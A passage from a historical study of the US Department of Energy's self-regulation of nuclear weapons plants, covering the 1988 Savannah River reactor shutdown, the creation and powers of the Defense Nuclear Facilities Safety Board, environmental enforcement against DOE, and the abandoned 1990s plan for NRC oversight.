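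Headquarters then sent a technical team from its new safety office, which arrived on August 12 and interviewed the staff. The staff indicated that they would do the same again in a similar situation. On August 15 the team recommended a shutdown, which the Assistant Secretary could order only if he found a "clear and present danger." He told GAO that he made that finding and asked for an order. The team did not know this, and after conference calls with the field office and the weapons program, its members believed that DOE had decided to send DuPont a stern letter instead. Feeling "backed in a corner," they withdrew their recommendation, and the Assistant Secretary then dropped the order.

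DuPont received the letter on August 17 and proposed shutting down the reactor. DOE agreed, and the reactor stopped that evening. Ahearne, the advisory committee's chairman, had heard about the restart problems from a newspaper reporter a week after DOE learned of them.

Peach concluded that the events had not endangered workers or the public and that press reports of a reactor "out of control" were wrong. The safety failure was that the staff continued without knowing why the reactor was behaving as it did. NRC rules required commercial operators to compare predicted with actual reactivity during a startup and respond to a large difference. A DOE order called for similar operating limits at the department's reactors, but Savannah River's limits did not include this comparison. DOE's safety office had told the site in October 1986 that its limits fell short of industry standards. A revision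 of the limits was still unfinished in August 1988 because of "higher priority work."

This is the strongest piece of evidence against self-regulation in the period. DOE knew the commercial standard, had adopted it on paper and had identified the shortfall two years earlier, yet the reactor kept running. A month after the shutdown, Richard Starostecki, a safety official Herrington had brought in from the NRC, warned in a memorandum that some senior DOE managers' attitude to reactor safety resembled the space program's attitude to safety before the *Challenger* accident.

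### The incidents that DOE had not made public

On September 30, 1988, two congressional committees released a 1985 memorandum by G. C. Ridgely, a DuPont supervisor, that ranked the 30 most significant reactor incidents at Savannah River between 1957 and 1985. During a restart in 1960, operators let power rise more than 12 times faster than the safe rate. In 1970 two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely attributed many of the incidents to "gross procedural violations."

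Another DuPont engineer, Frederick Christensen, described a near miss in 1965. A foreman trying to stop a coolant leak was about to cut off the reactor's water, which might have caused a steam explosion, when a senior supervisor stopped him. An official at DOE's Idaho office counted as many as 43 unplanned reactor shutdowns a year at Savannah River, far more than at commercial plants.

The public had not known about the accidents. DOE first said that it had not known about them either until its inspectors looked into the August power surge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. Within days DOE retracted this, and a spokesman acknowledged that DuPont had notified both DOE and the AEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

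DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, called the criticism "a bum rap" and said the company had informed the regional federal offices. Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a partisan defense of the plant, describes a formal system for reporting reactor incidents that dated from 1967, with summaries sent to DOE twice a year. DOE's reversal supports the company on this point.

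The reports seem to have gone no further than local and regional managers. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC in the 1960s, did not recall hearing of many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, the former head of ERDA, suggested to Physics Today that local officials had not wanted to worry their superiors, alarm neighbors or cast doubt on the supply of plutonium and tritium. An independent regulator would have needed its own reporting channel that bypassed managers with an interest in protecting production.

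DuPont's case was weaker on the condition of its reactors. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates* reported that DOE officials later became concerned that the company was not telling them everything about structural problems, after they found an internal memorandum on cracks in a pipe at the L-reactor. The memorandum was dated April 19, long before DuPont reported the cracks. In January 1989 operators damaged pipes and valves at one of the idle reactors, and managers took nearly three days to report it.

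Herrington conceded that DOE's managers and the plant operators had become "too cozy", and that the department had often overlooked safety to keep production on schedule. Production eventually suffered too. Half of any supply of tritium decays every 12.3 years, so warheads need regular refills, and Savannah River was the only source. Westinghouse replaced DuPont there in the spring of 1989. Two years later, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991), DOE still had not restarted a reactor and planned to put the P-reactor on standby.

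### Hanford, Fernald and Rocky Flats

DOE's own staff judged Hanford's N Reactor less severely than outside specialists did. Like the Chernobyl reactors, it used graphite to sustain the reaction and water to cool it, and it had no concrete containment dome. By 1986 it was three years past its expected life. A DOE team reviewed it after Chernobyl and decided that nothing drastic was necessary. Herrington then asked six outside specialists for their own assessment. Two suggested closing the reactor, and the other four wanted faster safety upgrades, including a way to shut it down remotely and protection against hydrogen buildup. DOE stopped the reactor in January 1987 for the upgrades and retired it the following year. The department deserves credit for seeking the second opinion and acting on it.

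Fernald, a plant near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the weapons reactors. The government considered closing it in the 1970s and therefore did not modernize it. When production goals rose in the early 1980s, the equipment was obsolete, and according to DOE's own documents, Fernald's managers emphasized production over workers' safety and health. In October 1988 critics attacked DOE for accidental leaks and deliberate dumping of uranium waste there, and Ohio's governor demanded that it close the plant permanently.

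At Rocky Flats, DOE had built a new plutonium building, Building 371, to reduce workers' radiation doses and protect the public in an earthquake or high winds. Design problems kept it from ever becoming fully operational, so plutonium processing continued in the buildings it was supposed to replace. In 1987 Peach estimated that repairing Building 371 would cost about $450 million. On September 29, 1988, a DOE inspector and two Rockwell employees walked into an unmarked room in Building 771, one of the old buildings, where workers were cleaning contaminated equipment. All three received small doses of radiation from plutonium. DOE closed the building on October 8.

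In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. DOE suspended plutonium work there in November, and Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offenses and paid $18.5 million. The charges concerned waste and water pollution, which environmental laws covered. The agents had no comparable nuclear safety law to enforce, because DOE wrote those safety rules itself.

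### How much of the harm self-regulation caused

Much of the weapons complex's worst damage occurred before DOE existed and had causes other than self-regulation. In the mid-1940s, Hanford released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air because the government was rushing to make plutonium and dissolved the used fuel before most of the iodine could decay. The country had no nuclear regulator of any kind at the time, so haste and limited knowledge explain those releases better than the choice of regulator.

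Much of the groundwater contamination at DOE's defense sites had accumulated over decades, but in 1986 some sites were still disposing of waste in ways that added to it. That year GAO found groundwater contamination at eight of the nine sites it reviewed, in many cases at hundreds to thousands of times the drinking water limits. Four of the nine did not fully comply with the Clean Water Act, and none had its final hazardous-waste permits. Ignorance no longer excused the new contamination, because Congress had passed the relevant laws and a federal court had ruled in 1984, in a case about Oak Ridge, that the hazardous-waste law applied to a weapons plant.

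Secrecy is harder to separate from self-regulation. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a history written for the Library of Congress, Offenhauer (2009) argues that Cold War urgency made both secrecy and the priority of production seem legitimate. Secrecy also limited what outsiders could check. Critics who studied Savannah River's waste tanks in the 1980s had more than 14,000 summaries of accidents, spills, repairs and exposures. But DOE and DuPont withheld the monthly technical reports and more detailed measurements, according to the critics' study, published by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2012). An outside regulator with security clearances could still have read those documents.

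Self-regulation was most clearly at fault when DOE knew of a hazard and had a standard to apply but did not make the contractor comply. This happened with the silenced alarms at Hanford and the operating limits at Savannah River. The known consequences were contamination inside the plants and a greater risk of an accident. No reviewer at the time attributed a specific number of deaths or illnesses to these failures.

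Independent regulation did not guarantee safety either. The worst US reactor accident of the period happened at Three Mile Island, which had an NRC license. DOE's task force drew a sensible lesson from the accident, recommending in 1981 that reactor operators learn more about reactor physics. The safety office repeated the advice in 1986. DuPont provided some training, but the program it considered comparable to the commercial industry's was not due to begin until the third quarter of 1989, after the company had handed the plant over to Westinghouse.

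## The advisory board Congress created in 1988 and its powers

On September 29, 1988, six weeks after the P-reactor shutdown, President Ronald Reagan signed a defense authorization act that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The Board can require DOE to hand over information and to answer its recommendations, normally in public, but it cannot require DOE to carry them out.

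### The bills before Congress

Congress began serious work on outside oversight in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident drew attention to DOE's reactors. Offenhauer adds two political reasons. The arms race with the Soviet Union was easing, which weakened the case for secrecy, and the Democrats had just won the Senate, which made John Glenn of Ohio chairman of its Governmental Affairs Committee. Glenn had been requesting GAO reports on the weapons plants since 1980, and the leaking uranium plant at Fernald was in his state.

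The proposals differed mainly in how far an outside body could bind DOE:

| Proposal | Outside body | What it could make DOE do |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 783 | The NRC | Submit to the NRC's jurisdiction |
| H.R. 2047, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington | A new agency under one administrator | Suspend operations or construction that endangered the public; meet the agency's standards for radioactive emissions |
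| S. 1085, from Glenn (H.R. 3123 in the House) | A new board of three experts | Carry out important recommendations, unless one of three exceptions applied |
| The defense authorization act for fiscal 1989, as passed | A new board of five experts | Answer each recommendation and explain any refusal |

Glenn told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his board's recommendations would be advisory and that it could not shut a plant. GAO's description of the bill to the same committee made it sound stronger. Peach (1987), in *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, explained that if the board considered a recommendation important for public health and safety, DOE could decline it only in these cases:

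- The measure was technically or economically infeasible. The president then had to certify to Congress that he supported DOE's refusal, or else order DOE to comply.
- DOE had no money for it. The facility then had to close unless the president asked Congress for the funds.
- The president exempted the facility because of a "paramount national security interest." An exemption lasted up to a year, and he could renew it.

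Glenn's board could not order a shutdown, but its recommendations could lead to one. A witness at the House hearings called such powers "advisory-plus."

### Who argued for and against enforcement

By mid-1987 even DOE accepted that it needed permanent outside reviewers, a year after telling GAO that they would add nothing. Secretary of Energy John Herrington wanted to appoint them himself, but most participants in the hearings preferred to leave that to the president and the Senate. The main dispute was over how much power the reviewers should have.

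Supporters of enforcement pointed to good advice that the government had ignored. In the late 1950s the AEC's reactor advisers had called a containment dome "essential" for Hanford's N Reactor, which never got one. A 1966 report that called for major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years. Sponsors of the stronger bills said they wanted oversight with "real teeth." Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and Robert Alvarez, an activist who joined Glenn's staff, wanted the NRC to regulate the plants.

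The NRC did not want the job. It said that it lacked the resources, that DOE's reactors differed from commercial ones, and that it had no experience of weapons production or its security. It also wanted to preserve the distinction between civilian and military uses of atomic energy. Congress could have met the practical objections with money and new staff, which it had to provide for the Board anyway, but not the last objection, which was a matter of policy.

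DOE and the Defense Department argued that the board should only give advice. DOE's Under Secretary, Joseph Salgado, told the Senate that public scrutiny would be enough to make a Secretary take the board seriously. He wanted the Secretary to keep the final decision because the Secretary also had to deliver warhead material on schedule. Supporters of the weapons program warned that without fresh tritium the country would be "unilaterally disarming."

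Glenn replied that much of what the board and DOE needed to discuss would be classified, so the public would never hear of it. He therefore wanted serious disagreements to go to the president. DOE had no good answer, because Salgado was relying on public embarrassment and a secret warning could not cause it.

### Why Congress settled on advice

The decision fell largely to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was responsible for DOE's weapons work and whose chairman, Sam Nunn of Georgia, wanted a board that would assist DOE. One of its subcommittees held five days of hearings in October and November 1987, and the committee then rewrote the part of Glenn's bill that set up the board. Its report on the bill, which Offenhauer quotes at length, gives several reasons:

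- Glenn's wording seemed to put a small leak on the same footing as an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and DOE might have to spend heavily on trivial risks.
- The Secretary needed to be free to let an old plant run down and save the money for a new one.
- Groups that opposed the weapons program might sue to make the board use its powers to the full.
- DOE's worst failures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states already regulated those.

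The committee also considered DOE's safety record good, citing low rates of injury and radiation exposure. DOE had earlier offered GAO the same weak evidence.

The first of these reasons concerned how strict the safety standard should be and did not settle who should enforce it. The committee addressed it by adopting the standard that the NRC applied to commercial plants, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which calls for reasonable assurance of safety but does not require operators to remove every risk. The NRC could enforce that standard with binding orders, so a moderate standard did not require a board without that power.

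The need for tritium was a better argument against giving the board binding powers. A body that could close Savannah River could cut off the country's only supply when nobody knew how many warheads the country would keep. But Glenn's bill let the president exempt a plant for national security reasons, so Congress could have protected production without making every recommendation optional. By the end of 1988, safety problems had stopped tritium production anyway, without an order from any outside regulator.

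The committee finished its version of the bill in November 1987 and expected Congress to pass it early the next year. The bill stalled for months before Congress attached it, with minor changes, to the annual defense authorization. Its terms were therefore largely settled before the P-reactor's failed restart. The list of Savannah River's 30 worst reactor incidents came out on September 30, the day after Reagan signed the act. In the last three months of his presidency, the *New York Times* ran 85 articles on DOE's nuclear problems, 39 on the front page.

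Some members of Congress tried to use this attention to strengthen the Board. In 1989 Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment to give it enforcement powers and a wider remit, and a House Armed Services subcommittee debated it. In July Glenn and nine other senators introduced a bill that would have changed some of the Board's functions and applied federal workplace safety law to DOE's nuclear sites (U.S. Senate, 1989). The Board remained advisory. These attempts came at the height of the publicity, so bad timing alone cannot explain why Congress chose an advisory board.

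### The Board's members and powers

The act added a new chapter to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now found at 42 U.S.C. 2286 and following sections. The Department of Energy's *Board Enabling Legislation* gives the chapter's text with amendments up to 1993. The president appoints five civilians to the board, subject to Senate confirmation. They must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety." No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them.

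Under the original rules, members served staggered five-year terms, could be reappointed, and could stay on after their terms ended until a successor took office. Three members made a quorum, although fewer could hold a hearing. The Board's law did not limit the grounds on which a president could remove a member, as the 1974 law that created the NRC did for its commissioners.

The Board has three main duties besides making recommendations. It reviews DOE's safety standards, including its orders, and how well each site applies them. It investigates any event or practice that has harmed or might harm public health and safety. It also examines the design of each new defense nuclear facility before construction starts, and monitors the work. By law, nothing the Board does or fails to do in these design reviews may delay construction.

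Congress gave the Board strong powers to collect information:

- It can subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the country, and a federal court can punish a refusal as contempt.
- It can set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy, even for classified information.
- It can station its own inspectors at any defense nuclear facility.
- The Secretary had to give it "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considered necessary.

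The access rule was weaker for contractors, who had to cooperate only as far as their contracts required or they agreed to. DOE wrote those contracts, so it could decide how much cooperation to require. The Board could still subpoena a contractor that refused.

Peach had asked Congress to amend Glenn's bill so that the Board would have to report to Congress every year and would have a specific duty to review DOE's safety analyses. The act requires the annual reports but only permits the Board to examine the analyses. Congress initially allowed the Board a staff of 100 for the whole complex. The Board could also get advice from the NRC's staff if the NRC consented.

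### How a recommendation proceeds

Suppose the Board had found in 1990 that the alarms at a Hanford waste plant were unreliable. It could raise the problem informally, or it could issue a formal recommendation, which would start the following procedure:

1. The Board sends the recommendation to the Secretary of Energy. Once he has it, the Board promptly publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and the public has 30 days to comment.
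2. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. The Board can allow him up to 45 more. He publishes his answer, and the public has another 30 days to comment.
3. If he rejects any of it, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. He publishes his reasons and sends them to the Senate committees on Armed Services and Appropriations and to the Speaker of the House.
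4. For anything he accepts, he has 90 days from the publication of his final decision to send the Board an implementation plan. He can take 45 more if he tells the Board and Congress why.
5. He then has one year to complete the plan. If he needs longer, he must tell Congress why and when he will finish.

If the Secretary of Energy accepted the recommendation at once and used all the time allowed without extensions, he would have 500 days to fix the alarms. If he missed the last deadline, the act required only another report to Congress. A 2013 amendment lengthened the process by letting the Secretary comment on a draft recommendation first, according to the DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2015).

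Even after accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can decline to carry it out if he decides that it is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would affect his ability to supply the weapons stockpile. He must then report this decision to the president and Congress in writing.

If the Board finds an "imminent or severe threat to public health and safety," a separate procedure replaces the first three steps. The Board sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the president at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the president, who decides whether to accept the recommendation. After the president receives it, the Board publishes it and sends it to Congress. The president must promptly tell Congress what he has decided and why.

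The Armed Services Committee cited Savannah River's reactors, which had run at excessive power levels, as an example of such a threat. Glenn had wanted the president to review a wider range of disputes, but the version Congress passed lets the Secretary reject an ordinary recommendation without anyone's approval. Even in an emergency, the Board cannot halt the plant while the president decides.

### The Board's powers compared with the NRC's

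The Board and the NRC get their powers from different chapters of the Atomic Energy Act. *Defense-Related Nuclear Laws* (House Committee on Armed Services, 2004) lists the Board as chapter 21, licensing as chapter 10 and enforcement as chapter 18.

| Power | The NRC, at a commercial plant | The Board, at a DOE defense facility |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The operator needs an NRC license to build and run the plant | None; the Board reviews designs but cannot delay construction |
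| Rule-making | Writes safety rules that bind operators | Recommends changes to DOE's standards; can write regulations only for its own work |
| Fines | Can fine an operator | None |
| Shutdown | Can order a plant to shut, or suspend or revoke its license | Can only recommend a shutdown |
| Access | Can inspect plants and records, and penalize an operator that refuses | Can station inspectors, demand reports and issue subpoenas |
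| Public hearings | People affected by a licensing decision can request a hearing, and the result can block a license | Can hold hearings but need not; the result does not bind DOE |

The NRC's and the Board's powers are most alike in access to facilities, but differ greatly in what can happen after an inspection. NRC inspectors who found that a plant's staff had silenced its alarms could cite the operator and start proceedings for a fine. The Board's inspectors would have to persuade DOE to act, and the Board could then recommend a remedy to the Secretary. The law that governs the Board, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, now describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

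Congress once gave the Board a veto. A December 1991 law barred the Secretary from resuming plutonium operations in the buildings at Rocky Flats until the Board was satisfied with his response to three of its recommendations. For those buildings, the Board's approval worked much like a license to restart. Congress could therefore give the Board binding power over a weapons plant without creating a new agency.

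### What lay outside the Board's remit

The Board oversees DOE facilities that handle nuclear material for national security purposes. Its statute, as amended through 1993, excludes the Navy's reactor program, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, and DOE sites that do no defense work. The statute covers DOE's nuclear waste storage, such as the tanks at Hanford and Savannah River, but not waste repositories licensed by the NRC.

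Congress also left the word "environment" out of the Board's mandate. The Armed Services Committee considered accidental releases from operating plants a safety matter and wanted environmental regulators to handle the cleanup of old contamination. It acknowledged that the two were sometimes hard to separate and did not want to forbid the Board to address cleanup. A leaking waste tank, for example, threatens both the soil and people nearby.

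In 1991 Congress specified that the Board's jurisdiction also covered the assembly, disassembly and testing of nuclear weapons, according to the DNFSB. This brought in the main work at Pantex. That year's defense authorization also excluded "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. The Board could question how Pantex workers took a warhead apart, but others remained responsible for the safety of the warhead's design.

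### How advice was meant to produce action

DOE often knew about its hazards. Six outside specialists reviewed the N Reactor after Chernobyl, and Peach told the Senate that almost all their recommendations had already appeared in DOE's own studies. But DOE had no duty to act on the specialists' advice or to explain a refusal. The 1988 act required a Secretary who rejected the Board's advice to give his reasons in writing. If an accident followed, investigators would have both the warning and his reply. The procedure also brought problems directly to the Secretary, bypassing local managers like those at Savannah River, who had apparently not passed incident reports on.

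The system also relied on the members' expertise, because a Secretary could not easily dismiss five respected nuclear safety specialists as uninformed. The first members began work in October 1989, more than a year after the act became law. Their chairman, John Conway, was an engineer and lawyer who had directed the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. John Crawford had led DOE's internal review after Three Mile Island, and Edson Case had run the NRC's reactor regulation office. Andrew Eggenberger specialized in earthquake engineering, and Herbert Kouts was a physicist known internationally for his work on nuclear safety.

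Conway later said that all five of the Board's first members had been involved with either the AEC or Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor program, which had a reputation for strict safety. Their experience helped them understand what DOE's engineers were telling them. They also came from the same small professional community as many of the people they were overseeing, and none had made a career as an outside critic.

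Publicity was supposed to put pressure on DOE. DOE wanted billions of dollars to rebuild its plants, and Congress was unlikely to provide the money if the public thought DOE could not run them safely. Newspapers, governors and neighbors could read in a published recommendation what the experts thought was wrong. The DNFSB also posts weekly and monthly reports from its staff at the sites, so outsiders can follow some problems that never lead to a formal recommendation.

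The Secretary had to explain a rejection to the Senate committees that authorized and funded his programs. Congress could then question him in public, cut a budget, or pass a special law like the one on Rocky Flats. In practice, Congress had the power to penalize DOE that the Board lacked, but it had to choose to use that power each time.

The Board's dependence on Congress was the weakest part of the design, because congressional attention was not constant. The House Armed Services Committee held 15 hearings on safety in the weapons complex in 1989 and many more over the next three years. After that, according to Offenhauer, interest "slackened greatly." Classified recommendations were exempt from publication, as Glenn had feared, so the Board depended even more on Congress for those. The act also required Congress to authorize the Board's budget every year.

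Glenn and others still doubted that advice would be enough, and Congress eased their concerns by promising to revisit the question. The act required the Board to recommend, in its fifth annual report, whether Congress should keep the Board, change it, abolish it or move to another form of independent oversight.

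## Outside regulation of some weapons-site work, and the abandoned plan to extend it, from 1984

Congress gave the Board no power to compel DOE, but other outside regulators had already begun to gain such power. From 1984, courts and Congress put the hazardous chemicals at weapons sites under the authority of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states, which can now fine DOE for breaking the rules. In 1996 DOE proposed to hand over nuclear safety to an independent regulator as well, but it dropped the plan about three years later.

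### Hazardous waste and the Oak Ridge ruling

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 requires anyone who treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste to have a permit from EPA or from a state whose program EPA has approved. DOE maintained that its weapons plants were exempt because the Act did not apply to activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act. In May 1983 DOE disclosed that Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE that year.

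DOE argued that the waste law would force it to reveal classified information. While the case was pending, the Justice Department advised that DOE could avoid particular requirements rather than the whole law, for example if a requirement conflicted with the secrecy rules for restricted data or prevented DOE from doing work that the Atomic Energy Act authorized.

The federal district court decided *LEAF v. Hodel* on April 13, 1984. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), the judge held that the waste law's requirements applied to Y-12 as long as they were consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. He also found that DOE had broken the water pollution law by discharging pollutants without a permit. DOE might therefore be excused from a specific rule because of secrecy, but it could no longer use secrecy to keep environmental regulators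 out of a weapons plant altogether.

Much of the waste at these sites was both chemically hazardous and radioactive. A 1987 federal rule split responsibility for this "mixed waste," as Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported at the time. EPA and the states would regulate the chemicals, and DOE would continue to regulate the radioactivity at its own sites. If a drum at Rocky Flats held solvent contaminated with plutonium, Colorado could regulate the solvent but not the plutonium.

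### Whether a state could fine the federal government

Ohio sued DOE in 1986 over the uranium plant at Fernald, which lacked the hazardous-waste permit that the law required. The two sides settled every issue except whether sovereign immunity protected DOE from state fines for past violations. They left that question to the courts and agreed on the amount DOE would owe if it lost.

In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that sovereign immunity protected DOE from "punitive" fines for past violations of the Clean Water Act and the federal hazardous-waste law. DOE had conceded that a court could order it to stop polluting and impose "coercive" fines if it disobeyed. Both laws let citizens and states sue the United States as a "person," but their penalty sections used the word in a sense that excluded the federal government. The Court would not infer a waiver of immunity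 from unclear wording.

Ohio objected that federal plants would not comply without the threat of punitive fines. The Court replied that coercive fines could cost as much once they started running, and that a federal agency was unlikely to defy an injunction. It admitted that an agency might break the law when the threat of a fine would have stopped it. This was a serious weakness for the states, because a plant manager could put off an expensive repair and owe nothing until a state discovered the violation, sued and won an order.

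Congress overrode much of the decision in less than six months. The *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, which became law on October 6, expressly waived the government's immunity from fines under the hazardous-waste law, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive." It also made several practical changes:

- EPA could take enforcement action against a federal agency in the same way as against a private company, although the agency could first confer with EPA's head.
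- States with approved programs could inspect federal sites, and the agency that owned the site had to repay the cost of inspections.
- Federal employees could face criminal prosecution under the waste laws, but their agencies could not.
- States generally had to spend the fines they collected on environmental projects or enforcement.

EPA explained that the waiver covered both single and repeated violations but was not retroactive, so it did not revive Ohio's claim. Congress also did not amend the Clean Water Act to change the Court's interpretation of it.

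The law restricted the storage of untreated hazardous waste, but DOE had no method for treating some of its mixed waste, so Congress suspended fines for these storage violations for three years. After that, DOE would remain immune as long as it followed an approved treatment plan and an order enforcing the plan. DOE had to give EPA and the governors an inventory of its mixed waste within 180 days, and then propose a plan with a schedule for treating the waste at each site. A state with the necessary authority had six months to approve, change or reject the plan, and could enforce the schedule once it was approved.

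### Why nuclear safety stayed with DOE

EPA and the states gained their authority through general environmental laws that already covered private companies. They needed only to show that Congress had not exempted DOE, or to persuade Congress to remove an exemption. The Atomic Energy Act, the general law on nuclear safety, exempted weapons plants from licensing.

Environmental laws also left most radioactive material to the Atomic Energy Act. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not cover nuclear materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. The 1992 Act kept this division by defining mixed waste as hazardous waste combined with nuclear material subject to the Atomic Energy Act. But EPA limited radioactive releases into the air, and agreements with EPA and the states governed the cleanup of old contamination at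 many sites.

| Subject at a weapons site | Source of the binding rules in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals in waste | EPA or the state |
| Radioactivity in the same waste | DOE |
| Chemical discharges into rivers | EPA or the state |
| Radioactive releases into the air | EPA |
| Cleanup of old contamination | Environmental laws and agreements with EPA and the state |
| Prevention of criticality accidents, plutonium fires and explosions | DOE, with advice from the Board |

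An outside regulator could therefore punish DOE for a leaking drum of solvent but not for a badly run plutonium line, because the regulator's authority depended more on the wording of the laws than on the size of the hazards.

### DOE's fines on its own contractors

Congress gave DOE more power over its contractors instead of creating an outside regulator for nuclear safety. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 continued the government's promise to cover contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. In return, it allowed DOE to fine contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules, initially up to $100,000 per violation per day.

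DOE first had to turn some of its requirements into formal regulations. It issued its enforcement procedure, Part 820, on August 17, 1993, according to DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2018). Another set of rules, Part 830, covers safety management at nuclear facilities. DOE can still rewrite these regulations, but it must first give the public notice that federal rule-making requires, so they are harder to change than an internal order.

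Under Part 820, DOE investigates a suspected violation and sends the contractor a preliminary notice, which may propose a fine. The contractor can contest the finding before DOE makes it final. This process improved on the handwritten lists that DOE's inspectors had given Hanford's contractor in the 1970s. But the 1988 law exempted several universities and nonprofit operators from paying fines, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore. In 2005 Congress replaced the exemption with a limit on fines tied to the operator's fee.

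Higher fines would still leave a gap in the system, because in a case like the P-reactor restart of 1988, DOE could fine the contractor under Part 820, but nobody could fine DOE for approving the restart.

Enforcement also depends on workers' willingness to report problems. GAO (2016) found DOE reluctant to hold contractors accountable for retaliation. DOE officials gave GAO examples in which the department had done little or nothing about the intimidation of workers who reported safety and other concerns. In one case a subcontractor lost its work after raising safety concerns, and in another a contractor allegedly dismissed an employee for cooperating with GAO. These cases give workers reason to doubt that DOE will protect them, though they do not show how often retaliation happens.

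### DOE's plan to give up self-regulation

The end of the Cold War revived the question of an independent regulator. In February 1994 the chairman of the House Committee on Resources and three other members introduced a bill that would have required the NRC to license all new DOE weapons and research facilities and a presidential commission to consider the existing ones. The DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) describes the March hearing on the bill. John Ahearne, who had led DOE's own safety advisers in 1988, supported NRC regulation. John Conway, the Board's chairman, opposed it, and DOE asked for time to study the idea. The bill never left committee.

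Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary took up the question early in 1995 and appointed a 25-member advisory committee under Ahearne and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA, the workplace safety agency. DOE (1995) presented the committee as part of a package of reforms and referred to a growing sentiment within the department on the issue. Federal Register (1995) defined the committee's remit, which covered new and existing nuclear facilities but excluded operations under an executive order that governs the Navy's reactors.

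The Ahearne committee finished its work in December 1995. Its report, *Improving the regulation of safety at DOE nuclear facilities* (1995), concluded that outside agencies should regulate essentially all safety at DOE's nuclear sites. It recommended using existing agencies and keeping a strong safety organization within DOE. The members could not agree whether nuclear safety should go to the NRC or to a restructured Board with regulatory powers. OSHA would regulate most worker protection, except where the nuclear regulator needed control to prevent accidents such as a criticality. EPA would keep its environmental role, and states could take on duties similar to those they had in regulating private industry.

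Joseph DiNunno, a member of the Board who sat on the committee, refused to endorse the report as a whole. DiNunno (1995), in *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno*, nevertheless agreed that DOE no longer had any reason in principle to regulate its own nuclear activities, apart from certain work supporting the weapons stockpile. He doubted that the benefits of outside regulation would justify the cost, which the committee had not had time to analyze. He also thought the report blamed self-regulation too much for old contamination, since most of it predated the environmental laws that now bound DOE.

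O'Leary accepted the committee's main conclusion. On receiving the report in January 1996, she set up a task force to plan the move to external regulation, as Grumbly (1996), the acting Under Secretary who led it, told the Board. By December the group had reduced its options to two:

| Option | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| The NRC and the Board share nuclear safety oversight permanently | $50–60 million |
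| The NRC takes full responsibility after a ten-year transition, and the Board closes | $150–200 million |

O'Leary chose the second option. DOE announced that it would phase out self-regulation over ten years, beginning with legislation by 1998. In March 1997 the NRC's commissioners voted to support external regulation with the NRC as the nuclear regulator, a role it had refused in the 1980s. They wanted Congress to provide the money and staff.

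### The NRC's trial run

O'Leary left office in January 1997, and her successor, Federico Peña, chose to test outside regulation before asking Congress for a law. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) reported that DOE's position was unclear by May 1998, because the department had promised to give up self-regulation but was now studying whether to do so. The NRC and OSHA also doubted DOE's commitment.

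DOE and the NRC signed an agreement on November 21, 1997, for a two-year program of "simulated regulation." They planned six to ten tests. For each, NRC staff would examine a site as if it held an NRC license, using a common set of core questions that NRC (1997) expected to inform the decision on legislation. The staff worked on site and sent DOE draft findings to comment on, as NRC (1998) reported, but they had no authority to order changes. They completed three tests:

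- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a research laboratory
- The Radiochemical Engineering Development Center at Oak Ridge, which processes highly radioactive materials
- The Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel at Savannah River, a storage pool for used reactor fuel from elsewhere

In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) presented the agency's results to Congress. The NRC had found no significant obstacle to regulating similar non-defense facilities and expected to require few changes at the three sites. She said DOE's own rules, "when adhered to," generally provided safety comparable to the NRC's. The NRC also concluded that regulating a whole site would be more efficient than regulating one building, because buildings shared services such as radiation protection and emergency planning.

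One remaining problem was that the NRC's rules for closing a facility aimed to release the land for any use, which might be unrealistic at DOE's most contaminated sites. Congress or the two agencies would also need to settle conflicts of interest and liability coverage. But the NRC had already dealt with some of these issues when it licensed DOE in March 1999 to store damaged fuel from Three Mile Island in Idaho. According to the NRC, this was the first license of its kind issued to the department.

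Dicus acknowledged that none of the three test sites was a defense facility and that they did not represent the whole DOE complex. The results were good evidence that the NRC could regulate a DOE research laboratory, but they could not show whether it could regulate warhead dismantling at Pantex.

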